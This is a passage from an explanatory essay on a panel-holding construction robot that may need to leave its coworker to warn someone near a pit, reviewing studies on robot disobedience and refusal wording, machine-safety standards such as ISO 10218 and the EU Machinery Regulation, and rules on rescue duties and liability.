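To avoid this problem, they wrote a story in which both choices require the rescuer to act. Two drunk people in a motorboat crash into a fisherman's boat on a cold autumn day, and all three fall into the water. A human or robot lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the two motorboaters. Participants rated their moral approval of the lifeguard's choice from 1 to 7.

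The first study had 216 Finnish-speaking participants. They approved of the robot's choice 1.01 points more when it saved the fisherman than when it saved the motorboaters, a medium-sized effect (d = 0.60, where d is the difference divided by the typical spread of the ratings). For the human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 points (d = 0.17), which could easily be due to chance.

Three more studies varied the robot's description or the people in the water. The first of the two middle columns below shows roughly how much of the variation in approval is explained by whom the lifeguard saved. The second shows roughly how much is explained by that choice mattering more for one kind of lifeguard than another.

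| Study | Participants | Whom the lifeguard saved | Difference between lifeguards | p-value for that difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 216 | 7.1% | 2.0% | .040 |
| 2a | 186 | 16.7% | 3.4% | .042 |
| 2b | 266 | 11.4% | 2.5% | .038 |
| 2c | 446 | 45.9% | 0.6% | .329 |

People clearly prefer the innocent fisherman, but it is much less clear that they hold robots to a special standard. In each of the first three studies, the evidence for a special standard only just passes the usual 5% significance threshold. The effect is probably real, though small, because it appeared again in a web survey of about 19,000 people, compared with 3,752 in the other seven experiments combined.

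Study 2c is closest to the panel case, because the lifeguard chose between one fisherman and one motorboater. People strongly disapproved of saving the motorboater, whether the lifeguard was a human or a robot. In the final study, where everyone in the water was equally innocent or equally to blame, the pattern reversed, and people preferred that the robot save the larger number.

The crew might therefore ask who was careless. If they think the second worker should have looked before walking backwards beside an open pit, they may be angrier with a robot that hurt the fitter to save that worker. Designers should expect this reaction, but they shouldn't program the robot to protect careless workers less. A moment's inattention doesn't make someone's death less serious, and a robot with four seconds to act can't investigate who is at fault.

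Appearance also mattered in these studies, but differently than in the 2016 experiments. People disapproved more when a humanlike android saved the motorboaters than when a human did, whether or not the researchers described the android as able to think for itself. They judged a floating drone more harshly than a human only when the researchers described it as having that ability. Malle and Scheutz, by contrast, found that people treated a humanoid robot much like a human. These findings may not conflict, because the two groups of researchers used different pictures and descriptions, and one measured approval while the other measured blame.

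### Disobeying an order

If the robot lets go after the fitter has said "hold it", people may also object to the disobedience itself. Sundvall and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which a human pilot or an AI receives an order to launch a missile strike that could kill bystanders. People blamed the pilot more for disobeying than for obeying, but blamed the AI equally for both. They also blamed the AI less than the pilot for disobeying.

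People judged a robot nurse more negatively than a human nurse for forcibly medicating a patient, but at least as positively for refusing to do so. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* uses findings like this to argue that people object to some of the moral decisions machines make, not to machines making moral decisions in general.

These results suggest that people may not hold disobedience against a robot more than against a person. In both stories, though, the agent avoided harm by disobeying, since it didn't fire the missile or didn't medicate the patient. The panel robot would disobey by letting go of something that could fall on the fitter. People who admire a robot for refusing to hurt a patient might feel differently about one that endangers its coworker.

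Few researchers have asked the people who would live or work with a disobedient robot for their views. Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) discussed the question with older people, informal carers and professional caregivers in *Can a Service Robot Which Supports Independent Living of Older People Disobey a Command?* Their scenario involved a re-enablement coach, a robot that helps people regain everyday abilities. Such a robot might decline to fetch a glass of water so that its user keeps walking to the kitchen. The views of the user and their carers matter a great deal in this case because the user's own independence is at stake, but the user's acceptance counts for less when a stranger's life is at risk.

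In other discussions, older people and carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK considered conflicts over how a care robot should be used. They favoured compromise, persuasion and negotiation. That is sensible when a robot and its user disagree about exercise, but there is no time to negotiate in the panel case.

### Working close to a robot

In *How automation level influences moral decisions of humans collaborating with industrial robots*, Eich, Klichowicz and Bocklisch (2023) asked 222 people, mostly students, what they would do in eight factory dilemmas, four about deaths and four about injuries. In one, a robot leaves its area and heads for five colleagues at a life-threatening speed, and the participant can stop it by pushing another colleague into its path.

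The situations also differed in how closely the person worked with the robot:

1. They did separate tasks in separate areas.
2. They shared a task without touching, for example with the robot holding a part in place while the person assembled it.
3. They shared a task and handed things to each other.
4. They handled the same part together, with the robot holding it and the person guiding it into position.

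Participants answered on a four-point scale from yes to no. They were more willing to harm one person to benefit several when the stakes were injuries rather than deaths, and when they worked more closely with the robot. Both effects were large, with a partial eta squared (which runs from 0 to 1) of 0.41 for stakes and 0.23 for closeness. The effect of stakes also depended on closeness. Eich and colleagues report the size of this interaction as 0.95, but their other figures give 0.095. They found no clear difference between the second and third levels of closeness.

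The researchers suggest that people who work closely with a robot may adapt to its way of reasoning, or leave too much of the responsibility to it. On a building site, a fitter might then stop watching for dangers that the robot could miss. But the experiment can't show that closeness caused the change. Each combination of closeness and stakes had only one story, so the stories also differed in other ways. Everyone also read them in the same order, from the most distant robot to the closest.

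It also measured what people would do themselves, not how they would judge a robot. A fitter who would sacrifice one colleague to save five might still object to a robot making the same choice, especially if the fitter would be the one sacrificed.

### Approval is not the same as being right

Designers can use these experiments to predict which choices will shock people and so need the most explanation. If most of a crew would be outraged by a robot that silently held the panel while someone fell, the designer has a practical as well as a moral reason to add a warning.

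However, the participants in these studies are reading about strangers. They usually know exactly what each choice will lead to, while the robot has to estimate it. They also have as much time as they want and are in no danger. A fitter whose foot was crushed could judge the choice very differently from a participant comparing lifeguards on a screen, and the second worker's family might disagree with both.

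Even a unanimous crew could be wrong, because people's approval sometimes depends on things that have no bearing on whether a choice is right. *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 118 people watched a robot refuse improper requests. Male participants liked a male-presenting robot more after it refused strongly, but liked a female-presenting robot less after the same behaviour. A designer might use such results to adjust how the robot speaks, but they don't help decide whether it should hold on or let go.

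### Does a reason make refusal more acceptable?

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) combines a vignette study with a simulation called the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym. In the vignette study, 54 people, mostly young adults in Ukraine, read ten short scenes in which someone asks a robot to do something clearly risky. In one, a supervisor tells the robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity.

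For each scene, a participant saw the robot respond in one of three ways. It complied, refused with empathy ("I'm worried this is unsafe – it could harm me or others"), or refused constructively by offering a safer way to do the job, such as fetching a dolly (a small wheeled platform) for the crate.

| Response | Average trust, from 1 to 7 |
| --- | --- |
| Comply | 2.84 |
| Empathic refusal | 6.11 |
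| Constructive refusal | 6.20 |

Participants trusted the robot far more when it refused, whether constructively or empathically, than when it complied. They judged the constructive refusals safest and the empathic ones most empathic. But these results don't show that giving a reason builds trust, because no participant saw a robot refuse without one. Most of the difference in trust could come from the robot not doing something dangerous. And since every request was clearly risky, the study can't show how people react when a robot refuses a safe request.

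The simulation does include a plain refusal. At each step, a simulated person gives a command, and the robot receives an uncertain estimate of its risk along with signals of the person's trust and mood. It can comply, refuse in one of four styles, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. The person's trust then changes roughly like this:

new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + gain from a safe outcome − loss from harm + gain from an explanation

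Here λ is the share of trust that fades at each step. An explanation raises trust in the simulation because the formula was written that way. The simulation can test which robots use that rule well, but it isn't independent evidence that real people follow it.

Kuzmenko and Shvai first tried simple policies. A robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2% of risky commands, and one that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold caused harm on 25.8%. They then trained four robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They tested these robots with familiar kinds of simulated people, and again under harder conditions, with unfamiliar people and changes such as noisier risk estimates.

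| Trained robot | Harm, familiar | Harm, stress | Refusals per episode, familiar | Refusals per episode, stress | Trust, familiar | Trust, stress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 1.7% | 9.9% | 14.2 | 27.9 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| With memory | 1.9% | 11.4% | 16.6 | 25.5 | 0.97 | 0.56 |
| With unsafe actions blocked | 1.3% | 8.3% | 15.6 | 31.2 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| With a limit on harm | 1.5% | 8.9% | 16.9 | 30.1 | 0.97 | 0.46 |

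Blocking unsafe actions worked best, but it didn't eliminate unsafe compliance, although the paper's abstract claims it did. Harm became several times more common under stress, even though the robots refused much more often. Kuzmenko and Shvai treat trust levels between about 0.6 and 0.8 as balanced. By that standard, the simulated people trusted all four robots too much in familiar conditions and too little under stress.

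The basic robot did much worse without options between obeying and refusing. When the researchers removed clarification and alternatives, harm in familiar conditions rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. The robot's F1 score, which here measures how well its refusals matched the commands that justified refusal, fell from 0.81 to 0.46. This fits the panel case, where shouting a warning or lowering the panel is often better than holding on silently or letting go.

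The design also seems inconsistent. Kuzmenko and Shvai say that a person's low trust raises the robot's risk threshold, which makes the robot refuse more. But a robot that refuses when the risk exceeds a threshold will refuse less often if the threshold goes up. Neither version would make much sense on the building site, because the fitter's opinion of the robot doesn't change how close the second worker is to the pit.

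### Choosing the words

A robot's protest can change what people ask it to do. Briggs and colleagues describe experiments in which participants told a small humanoid robot to knock over towers of drink cans. When they chose the red tower, which the robot had just finished building, it protested and eventually showed signs of distress. It gave in after three repeated requests. If other towers were still standing, nearly everyone responded to the protest by sending the robot to one of them. Many later came back to the red tower, but between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot ran out of protests. A person secretly controlled the robot, and only some cans were at risk, whereas the fitter would have far more to lose by giving in.

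The wording of a refusal affects how people see the robot. In another experiment, 58 people watched videos of a Pepper robot with two people playing a board game. When one player leaves the room, the other asks the robot to give a hint or to look for money in the absent player's wallet. The robot either replies with a mild question, such as whether the player should be asking that, or rebukes the player by saying the request is wrong.

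People thought the rebuke was much too harsh a response to the hint, and the robot became clearly less likeable only in that case. There was weaker evidence that they found the mild question too soft in the wallet case. The later study by Mott, Smith and colleagues also supported replies in proportion to the violation. Briggs and colleagues suggest that a robot unsure how strongly to object should lean towards the milder reply.

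The fitter did nothing improper by saying "Hold it", so the panel robot has no reason to rebuke them. Saying "You shouldn't have told me to hold on" would blame the fitter for not seeing a pit behind them. The robot can give the same reason without blaming them by saying "Someone's at the pit".

A mild question could also be a mistake if it hides the urgency. Briggs and colleagues expect that a refusal will be effective under time pressure only if it is brief, and in a dangerous situation only if it is direct and clear. They haven't tested these hypotheses, but they cite healthcare research in which very polite phrasing was less persuasive than direct phrasing.

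They also give an example of a conversation that improves the robot's decision. A small robot on a desk refuses to walk forward, saying there is no support ahead. The person promises to catch it and repeats the instruction, and the robot walks. The robot's rule was right, but it didn't know the person would catch it, and it learned this because it had explained its refusal. A fitter who hears "pit" can likewise reply that the crew has covered it.

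Robohub's *What should a robot do?* (2014) describes how eight people ranked the behaviour of a delivery robot that needs a lift, in twelve situations. The robot could give way, do nothing, tell the person to get out, or explain that its delivery was urgent and ask whether the person was in a hurry. For urgent mail, the respondents ranked this last option best and doing nothing worst. For ordinary mail, they wanted the robot to give way.

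The survey supports the common-sense view that a robot with an urgent reason should say so, but eight people are far too few to settle the question, and a late parcel is much less serious than a fall. The researchers then programmed a robot to follow the rankings. One of them was also working on a robot that makes short, jerky movements when it and a person reach for the same object, so that people can see it hesitate. A panel robot shouldn't jerk while it carries a load, but it could turn its head to show hesitation.

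### What the panel robot could say in one second

None of these experiments tested what a robot should say when it might abandon a coworker, so this advice for the panel case is an inference from them. The advice also depends on the robot speaking at an ordinary rate of about two and a half words per second. At that rate, the empathic refusal in Kuzmenko and Shvai's study takes more than four seconds, and the second worker would reach the edge before the robot finished.

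The robot can shout "Stop! Pit!" in one second. "Stop" is an instruction to the second worker, and "Pit" gives both workers the reason. The robot should shout this while it still has hold of the panel, because the second worker may stop, and then the robot may have no reason to leave. It should sound alarmed and doesn't need to say "Excuse me", even though the polite robot in the Hertfordshire experiment got more people to respond to its warnings.

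If the panel is on a trestle, the robot can go to the pit while it shouts. If the panel is light enough that it would only bruise the fitter, the robot needs to shout "Panel!" before letting go. Suppose this extra shout takes half a second, and releasing the panel and blocking the way takes two and a half. With the first shout, that adds up to exactly four seconds, so there is no time for an apology or an estimate of the risk. If the panel would crush the fitter, the robot should keep holding it and keep shouting.

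These few words are more useful if the crew agrees on them at the same briefing where they learn when the robot may leave. If everyone has practised stepping clear when they hear "Panel!", the fitter doesn't have to work out what the robot means.

### What it should explain afterwards

Once the second worker is safe and the robot has checked that the fitter is unhurt, the robot has time to explain its choice properly. Briggs and colleagues recommend that robots reason with a theory of blame, such as the Path Model by Malle and others. In that model, people first ask whether an agent caused the bad outcome. If it did so on purpose, they consider how good its reasons were. If it did so unintentionally, they ask whether it was obliged to prevent the outcome and able to do so.

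A useful explanation would answer those questions for whatever happened:

- **The robot left and the fitter got a bruise.** It should say that it let go deliberately, because the second worker was a step from the edge and hadn't reacted to the shout.
- **The robot left but nobody was in danger.** It should say what it saw, admit that it was wrong and tell the crew what it had missed.
- **The robot held on and the second worker fell.** It should say that it shouted, and that it couldn't leave without dropping the panel on the fitter.

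This might help. *Who is responsible?* (2025), which is about robot errors, cites research in which people changed their judgements of blame when they received new evidence. The fitter had their back to the pit, so the robot's account could give them a lot of new evidence, and a few seconds of its video could give them more. But the paper also says that people can be biased when they feel less need to justify their blame, as they may with members of another group. A crew that sees the robot as an outsider might be less willing to listen.

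People may also give a robot less credit for good intentions. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites more than 80 experiments from which researchers concluded that people judge machines mainly by outcomes, and humans more by their intentions. If that applies here, sincerely saying "I thought they were falling" would excuse a human helper more than it would excuse the robot. After a false alarm, the robot would probably do better to explain what will change than to keep defending its estimate.

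The explanation has to be true as well as convincing, because a false one could persuade the crew to accept a bad decision and leave the fault in place for the next shift. Briggs and colleagues warned in 2021 against letting neural language models write a robot's refusals, because such models could produce fluent text whether or not it was accurate. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a designer should still build the explanation from the robot's recorded sensor data and decisions, so that a supervisor can check it.

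### Going back to the panel

The robot shouldn't pick the panel up again as soon as the danger has passed, because the fitter may be shaken or have a hand under it. If someone else could walk into the pit, the robot might have to leave again, so it should first ask a person to block off the pit or stand guard.

It can then ask the fitter, "Ready to lift?" and wait for an answer, since talking now delays only the work. The robot should take the full weight and show that the panel is steady before the fitter steps back under it. It should also tell the fitter what to count on, for example that it will hold the panel until the bolts are in and that, if it sees another danger, it will only shout. It should promise this only if its program will keep it there.

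The fitter may say no and ask for a trestle or a human helper instead. The robot should accept that without arguing, because nobody's safety now depends on its help.

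## What machine-safety rules allow and who is responsible

Even if a whole crew would accept a robot leaving its work to save someone, the robot still has to meet machine-safety rules. Engineers and lawmakers wrote these rules mainly to stop machines from injuring people, and the rules leave little room for a machine that moves to protect someone from something else. They also affect who is responsible when someone gets hurt.

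### How machine safety works

Before selling a robot, its maker lists the ways the robot could injure someone, such as an arm hitting a head or a gripper losing power. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, sets an order for dealing with these hazards. The maker must eliminate each one through design if possible, add protective measures if not, and tell users about any risk that remains. The maker must also consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use.

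Many protective measures depend on safety functions. A safety function reduces a risk, and the risk may grow if the function fails. For example, a laser scanner may halt an arm when somebody comes too close. An ordinary function can fail occasionally, but a safety function needs proven reliability. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its 2025 edition gives a default reliability level for each function. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, by an engineer active in ISO's robotics committee, lists these examples:

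| Safety function | What it does | Default level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emergency stop | Ends all hazardous machine functions | PL c |
| Protective stop | Ends the hazardous functions that the protective devices control | PL d |
| Enabling function | Triggers a protective stop, for instance when an operator releases a hand-held switch | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Limits speed to 250 millimetres per second or less | PL d |

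PL stands for performance level, on a scale from a to e. Under ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines the scale, a function at level d must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. For a robot that works 2,000 hours a year, that is less than one dangerous failure in 500 years. A designer may depart from the default level but must then do a more thorough risk assessment. According to Universal Robots' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, Part 1 of the standard now requires more than twenty safety functions, up from a few in 2011.

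All four functions in the table deal with danger from the robot's own movement, so they stop or slow the robot. The robot doesn't need to understand the scene to do this. It can stop whenever there is any doubt, and a false alarm usually delays work by only a few seconds.

### Why a rescue fits badly

A rescue requires the robot to start a new movement rather than stop one it is already making. Engineers can test the same stop thousands of times, but the robot's path to a pit depends on where the pit and the person are and what the robot is carrying. The maker also can't list hazards like pits in advance, because they vary by site and may change daily.

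A rescue also depends on uncertain perception. ProAgent, the system that decides for itself when to step in, made about 11 false triggers an hour when it had only a general role. If only one in a thousand of those made a robot let go of its load, the robot would still drop something about every 90 hours, more than 10,000 times as often as level d allows a dangerous failure. The comparison is rough, though no plausible correction would close the gap. Performance levels measure failures of the control system, and a false trigger can happen when every component is working properly.

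The robot's protections can also hinder a rescue. In speed and separation monitoring, one of the methods ISO 10218 allows for shared work, the robot slows down or stops as a person gets closer, but a rescuer has to move quickly towards someone. At the reduced speed of 250 millimetres per second, a robot's hand would travel only one metre in the four seconds of the panel case.

Another method, power and force limiting, allows contact but restricts how hard the robot may press. IBF Solutions distinguishes between pushing a person, who can still move away, and clamping them in place. A robot that gently blocked the second worker with a padded arm might stay within the limits, but one that pinned the worker against a fence might exceed them.

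A shouted warning avoids nearly all of these problems, because it requires no movement.

### When stopping isn't safe

The rules address the danger of a robot dropping its load when it stops or loses power. IBF Solutions explains that the new standard calls for a normal stop, such as one at the end of a shift, that doesn't unintentionally release the load. The European Union's Regulation requires makers to pay particular attention to keeping a machine from dropping any piece it holds, including when the power fails.

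The Regulation also doesn't require an emergency stop on a machine if one wouldn't lessen the risk. Where a machine has one, the stop must halt the hazardous process without creating additional risks and, where necessary, trigger certain safeguard movements. Lowering the panel onto a trestle could reasonably count as a safeguard movement. All of this protects the fitter but not the second worker.

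Stopping can also trap people. If a wheeled robot is in the only doorway of a burning building, its scanners detect people running towards it, so it halts and stays there as long as they are close. The safe state is a few metres away, outside the doorway. Somebody has to push the robot there unless it is designed to move clear by itself. The Regulation perhaps allows such a design, since it lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation.

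Robots that balance pose a further problem because cutting their power may make them fall. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, a functional-safety engineer warns that a humanoid that loses power could fall over and crush someone. Some models weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms).

### What the current texts cover

ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 1 of ISO 10218, covers the robot by itself. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers its integration into a working installation. Since 7 September 2026, makers who follow these standards have been presumed to conform to the corresponding requirements of the EU's current Machinery Directive. Both parts apply to workplaces that exclude the public. Part 1 also excludes mobility hazards when a robot is part of a mobile platform, so it covers the panel robot's grip more fully than its travel to the pit.

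The safety standard in force for care robots in June 2026 was ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014). It covers mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was then in final approval and extends to professional and commercial service robots, but not to industrial ones. A 2024 draft of the replacement has sections on autonomous decisions and on instability while carrying loads. Both subjects matter for the panel robot, but the draft treats them as hazards of the robot itself.

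According to BSI, the British standards body, these standards leave a gap for humanoids at work because ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility and ISO 13482 doesn't address industry. To fill it, ISO is developing *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which covers robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. The standard was a committee draft in June 2026, and a second part will deal with integrating such robots into workplaces. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the work, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. Mint likewise reports that ISO expects to publish by mid-2028.

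In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety and fewer dealt with standards. Sárosi also found that the adaptation of key safety standards has lagged behind the technology.

The Machinery Regulation doesn't apply until 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive (date confirmed in a Northern Ireland Assembly document). According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a law of July 2026 moved the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery out of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write them into the Machinery Regulation. Until harmonised standards are available, makers must still assess the risks. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to take account of the current state of science and technology to avoid liability.

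The ISO scopes and summaries and the section headings of ISO 10218-1 don't mention protecting people from dangers the robot did not create. A detailed clause could still address this, so an integrator would need to check the full texts. The Regulation's requirements for control systems don't mention it either. The closest provision, on operating positions, requires the maker of a machine meant for a hazardous environment to provide adequate means to protect the operator against foreseeable hazards. That suits an excavator with a reinforced cab, but it would hardly cover the second worker, who isn't operating the robot.

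### Could a maker include rescue in the robot's task?

One requirement nearly forbids an improvised rescue. If a machine has self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, its control system must not cause it to perform actions "beyond its defined task and movement space". A panel robot that learns from experience and decides on its own to run to a pit would breach this requirement.

The maker could define the task more broadly. The robot's task might be to hold panels, warn anyone who approaches a marked pit and, once its load is secure, block the way. Its movement space would then include the route to the pit. Under the Regulation, such a machine should also, where relevant, communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. The robot could do this briefly by shouting "Panel!" before letting go.

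But a broader task doesn't remove the other requirements. The panel still must not fall, so the Regulation would allow the robot to leave a secured load but not to drop the panel on the fitter. The pit warning might also become a safety function. If the site put up fewer barriers because the robot was watching, a failure of the warning would increase the risk, which fits the Regulation's definition of a safety function. The maker would then have to prove that a camera and an AI model were reliable enough, and might prefer to omit the warning. It is more sensible to keep the barrier and treat the robot's warning as an extra precaution.

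### What humanoids do near people in 2026

Most makers of humanoid robots are still working on how to keep them from hurting anyone. Mint reports that Digit, a humanoid from the Oregon company Agility Robotics, works inside a Plexiglas cage at an auto-parts factory. Makers told the newspaper they knew of no one seriously injured or killed by a humanoid. This is only mildly reassuring, because few humanoids work close to people yet.

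Agility Robotics had promised that its next Digit would be the first "cooperatively safe" humanoid, and in September 2026 it announced Digit 5. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports the company's claim that the robot continuously watches for people and avoids them, stops or sits down in response. In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. NVIDIA says that its hardware and software are part of the system that detects people. These descriptions come from the companies themselves, and the promotional video is not a safety test.

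Crouching makes sense for a robot that might otherwise fall on someone, but it would be a bad response in the panel case. The company says Digit 5 can repeatedly lift up to 50 pounds (about 23 kilograms). If it knelt because the second worker came near, its end of the panel would go down too, possibly onto the fitter.

Other makers described their own solutions to Mint:

- Neura Robotics says its 176-pound humanoid tries to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling.
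- Dexmate uses a wheeled base with a low centre of mass and says its robot will not fall.
- Nvidia says its safety system interprets sensor data about possible hazards, stops the robot when conditions aren't safe and otherwise lets it keep working.
- Noble Machines is developing a humanoid for construction sites and argues that the greatest safety feature may be sending a robot into a dangerous place instead of a person.

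Only Noble Machines' argument is about protecting people from dangers the robot didn't create, and the protection it describes is keeping people away from those dangers. None of these claims describes a robot that notices someone in trouble and goes to help.

### Legal duties to rescue

A person in the robot's position might have a legal duty to act, depending on the country. In England and most US states, a bystander generally has no duty to rescue a stranger. Exceptions include people who created the danger or have a special responsibility for the victim.

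German and French criminal law impose a general duty to help people in danger, within limits. In Germany, a person must help in an accident if help is necessary and can reasonably be expected of them, particularly if they can give it without considerable danger to themselves and without breaching other important duties. In France, a person must help someone in peril, either by acting or by calling for help, if they can do so without risk to themselves or others. The maximum sentence in France is normally five years in prison.

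A human helper could probably keep hold of the panel without committing an offence in either country. A German court could treat holding it up as another important duty, and in France the fitter would be a third party at risk. Neither limit would excuse staying silent, since shouting puts nobody at risk.

Legal duties to rescue fall on people, so a robot can't commit the offence. Its designer, who may be far away and unaware of the emergency, hasn't failed to help anyone in the sense these laws intend, but a supervisor who receives the robot's alarm and ignores it might have. The employer's and designer's moral duty to protect is therefore wider than the legal duty to rescue.

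EU law also protects workers who act in an emergency. The 1989 framework directive on safety at work requires that workers be able to take appropriate steps when they or others are in serious and imminent danger and they can't contact their superior. They must not be disadvantaged for doing so unless they were careless or negligent. This rule would protect a human helper who left a task to save someone, but not the maker of a robot that did the same.

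### If the robot stays and the second worker is hurt

The employer is most likely to be responsible. Employers in the EU and the UK must protect workers from risks on site, and it is hard to defend leaving a pit open with no barrier, whatever the robot did. In many countries, injured workers receive insurance payments without having to prove fault, but have a limited right to sue their employer.

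The maker faces less legal risk. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Few people would expect a panel-lifting machine to rescue passers-by. If the maker had advertised that the robot warns of falls and it gave no warning, the second worker would have a much stronger case against the maker.

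This gives makers an unfortunate reason not to add a warning, since a robot can't fail to give a warning that its maker never promised. The incentive may weaken if spoken warnings become common, because a maker that leaves them out could then find it harder to argue that its robot is as safe as people may expect.

The integrator, which adapts the robot to the site, could share responsibility if its risk assessment relied on the robot to watch the pit. The fitter, who operated the robot but never saw the second worker, did nothing wrong.

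The robot's records may become important evidence. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires software that performs a safety function to record its safety-related decisions, and the record must be kept for one year. But its only purpose is to show a national authority that the machine complies, so the second worker would have to obtain it another way, perhaps through a court order under the Product Liability Directive.

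### If the robot leaves and the fitter is hurt

Here the maker faces a far greater risk of liability. Its robot dropped a load on the person it was working with, which is close to the standard example of an unsafe machine. If the second worker was never in danger, the maker has almost no defence.

If the danger was real, the maker might plead necessity, meaning that the harm was justified because it prevented a greater one. German criminal law accepts this defence only if the interest saved substantially outweighs the one harmed. Bruising a fitter's shoulder to prevent a probable death would probably pass that test, but crushing the fitter's legs might not. It also isn't clear that courts would treat the maker, which decided months earlier and for fitters it had never met, like a human helper who decides on the spot.

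Responsibility moves to the integrator if it gave the robot the wrong information, such as a site map that showed a covered pit as open, or to the employer if it knew that the robot might leave and still let the fitter work under an unpropped panel. An employer that adds a rescue function to a finished robot can also take on a manufacturer's obligations. This happens if the original manufacturer didn't foresee the change and it creates a new hazard that calls for extra protection, because the Regulation then treats it as a substantial modification.

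Overall, a maker that wants to avoid lawsuits will build a robot that stays. When letting go of the panel would crush the fitter, there is also a moral case for holding on. When the panel is on a trestle, leaving also carries little legal risk, so the maker has little legal excuse for a robot that stands still.

### If a human overrides the robot

Slavkovik and colleagues propose that a person who overrides a robot's refusal must accept liability and, if the override breaks a norm, must understand that it does. This has some appeal because people who can force a machine to act without facing consequences may do it carelessly, and it seems unfair to blame a maker whose robot refused.

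Transferring liability to the person who overrides a robot works best when that person has time to decide and is risking something of their own. A passenger who orders a robot taxi off-road can read a notice about damage to the car and decide whether to pay for it. The fitter has four seconds to decide, with a panel overhead and no view of the pit. Nobody can understand a transfer of liability in that time, let alone agree to it freely. Slavkovik and colleagues warn that an operator might override a robot to protect themselves and endanger other workers. The fitter has a strong motive to do this, but a person who is afraid of being crushed isn't making a considered choice to accept legal responsibility.

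The transfer would also conflict with existing law. Under the framework directive, workers' own safety obligations don't affect the employer's responsibility, and under the Product Liability Directive, a maker can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. So even if the fitter agreed to everything, the second worker could still bring a claim against the employer or the maker. The transfer would also give makers an incentive to program their robots to object to almost everything, so that users had to accept liability to get any work done.

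The Regulation already gives people one override that doesn't require them to accept anything, the emergency stop. It must work at all times, and nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone gives the command. If the fitter presses the button while the robot is holding the panel, the robot has to stop without dropping it, which has the same effect as "hold it". If somebody presses it while the robot is on its way to the pit, the rescue ends. Slavkovik and colleagues would not let a user override a refusal that protects other people, but a robot sold in the EU will have to obey the stop button even then.

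A fairer rule would judge the fitter by what a reasonable person would have done with the same few seconds and the same information. A fitter who shouted "hold it" in fear would normally not be liable, while one who had seen the second worker and kept the robot there to save time might be. A supervisor who had a minute to look at the pit and still overrode the robot would bear more responsibility. The employer would remain responsible for the overall arrangement, because it decided who could override the robot and whether anyone had to stand under the panel.
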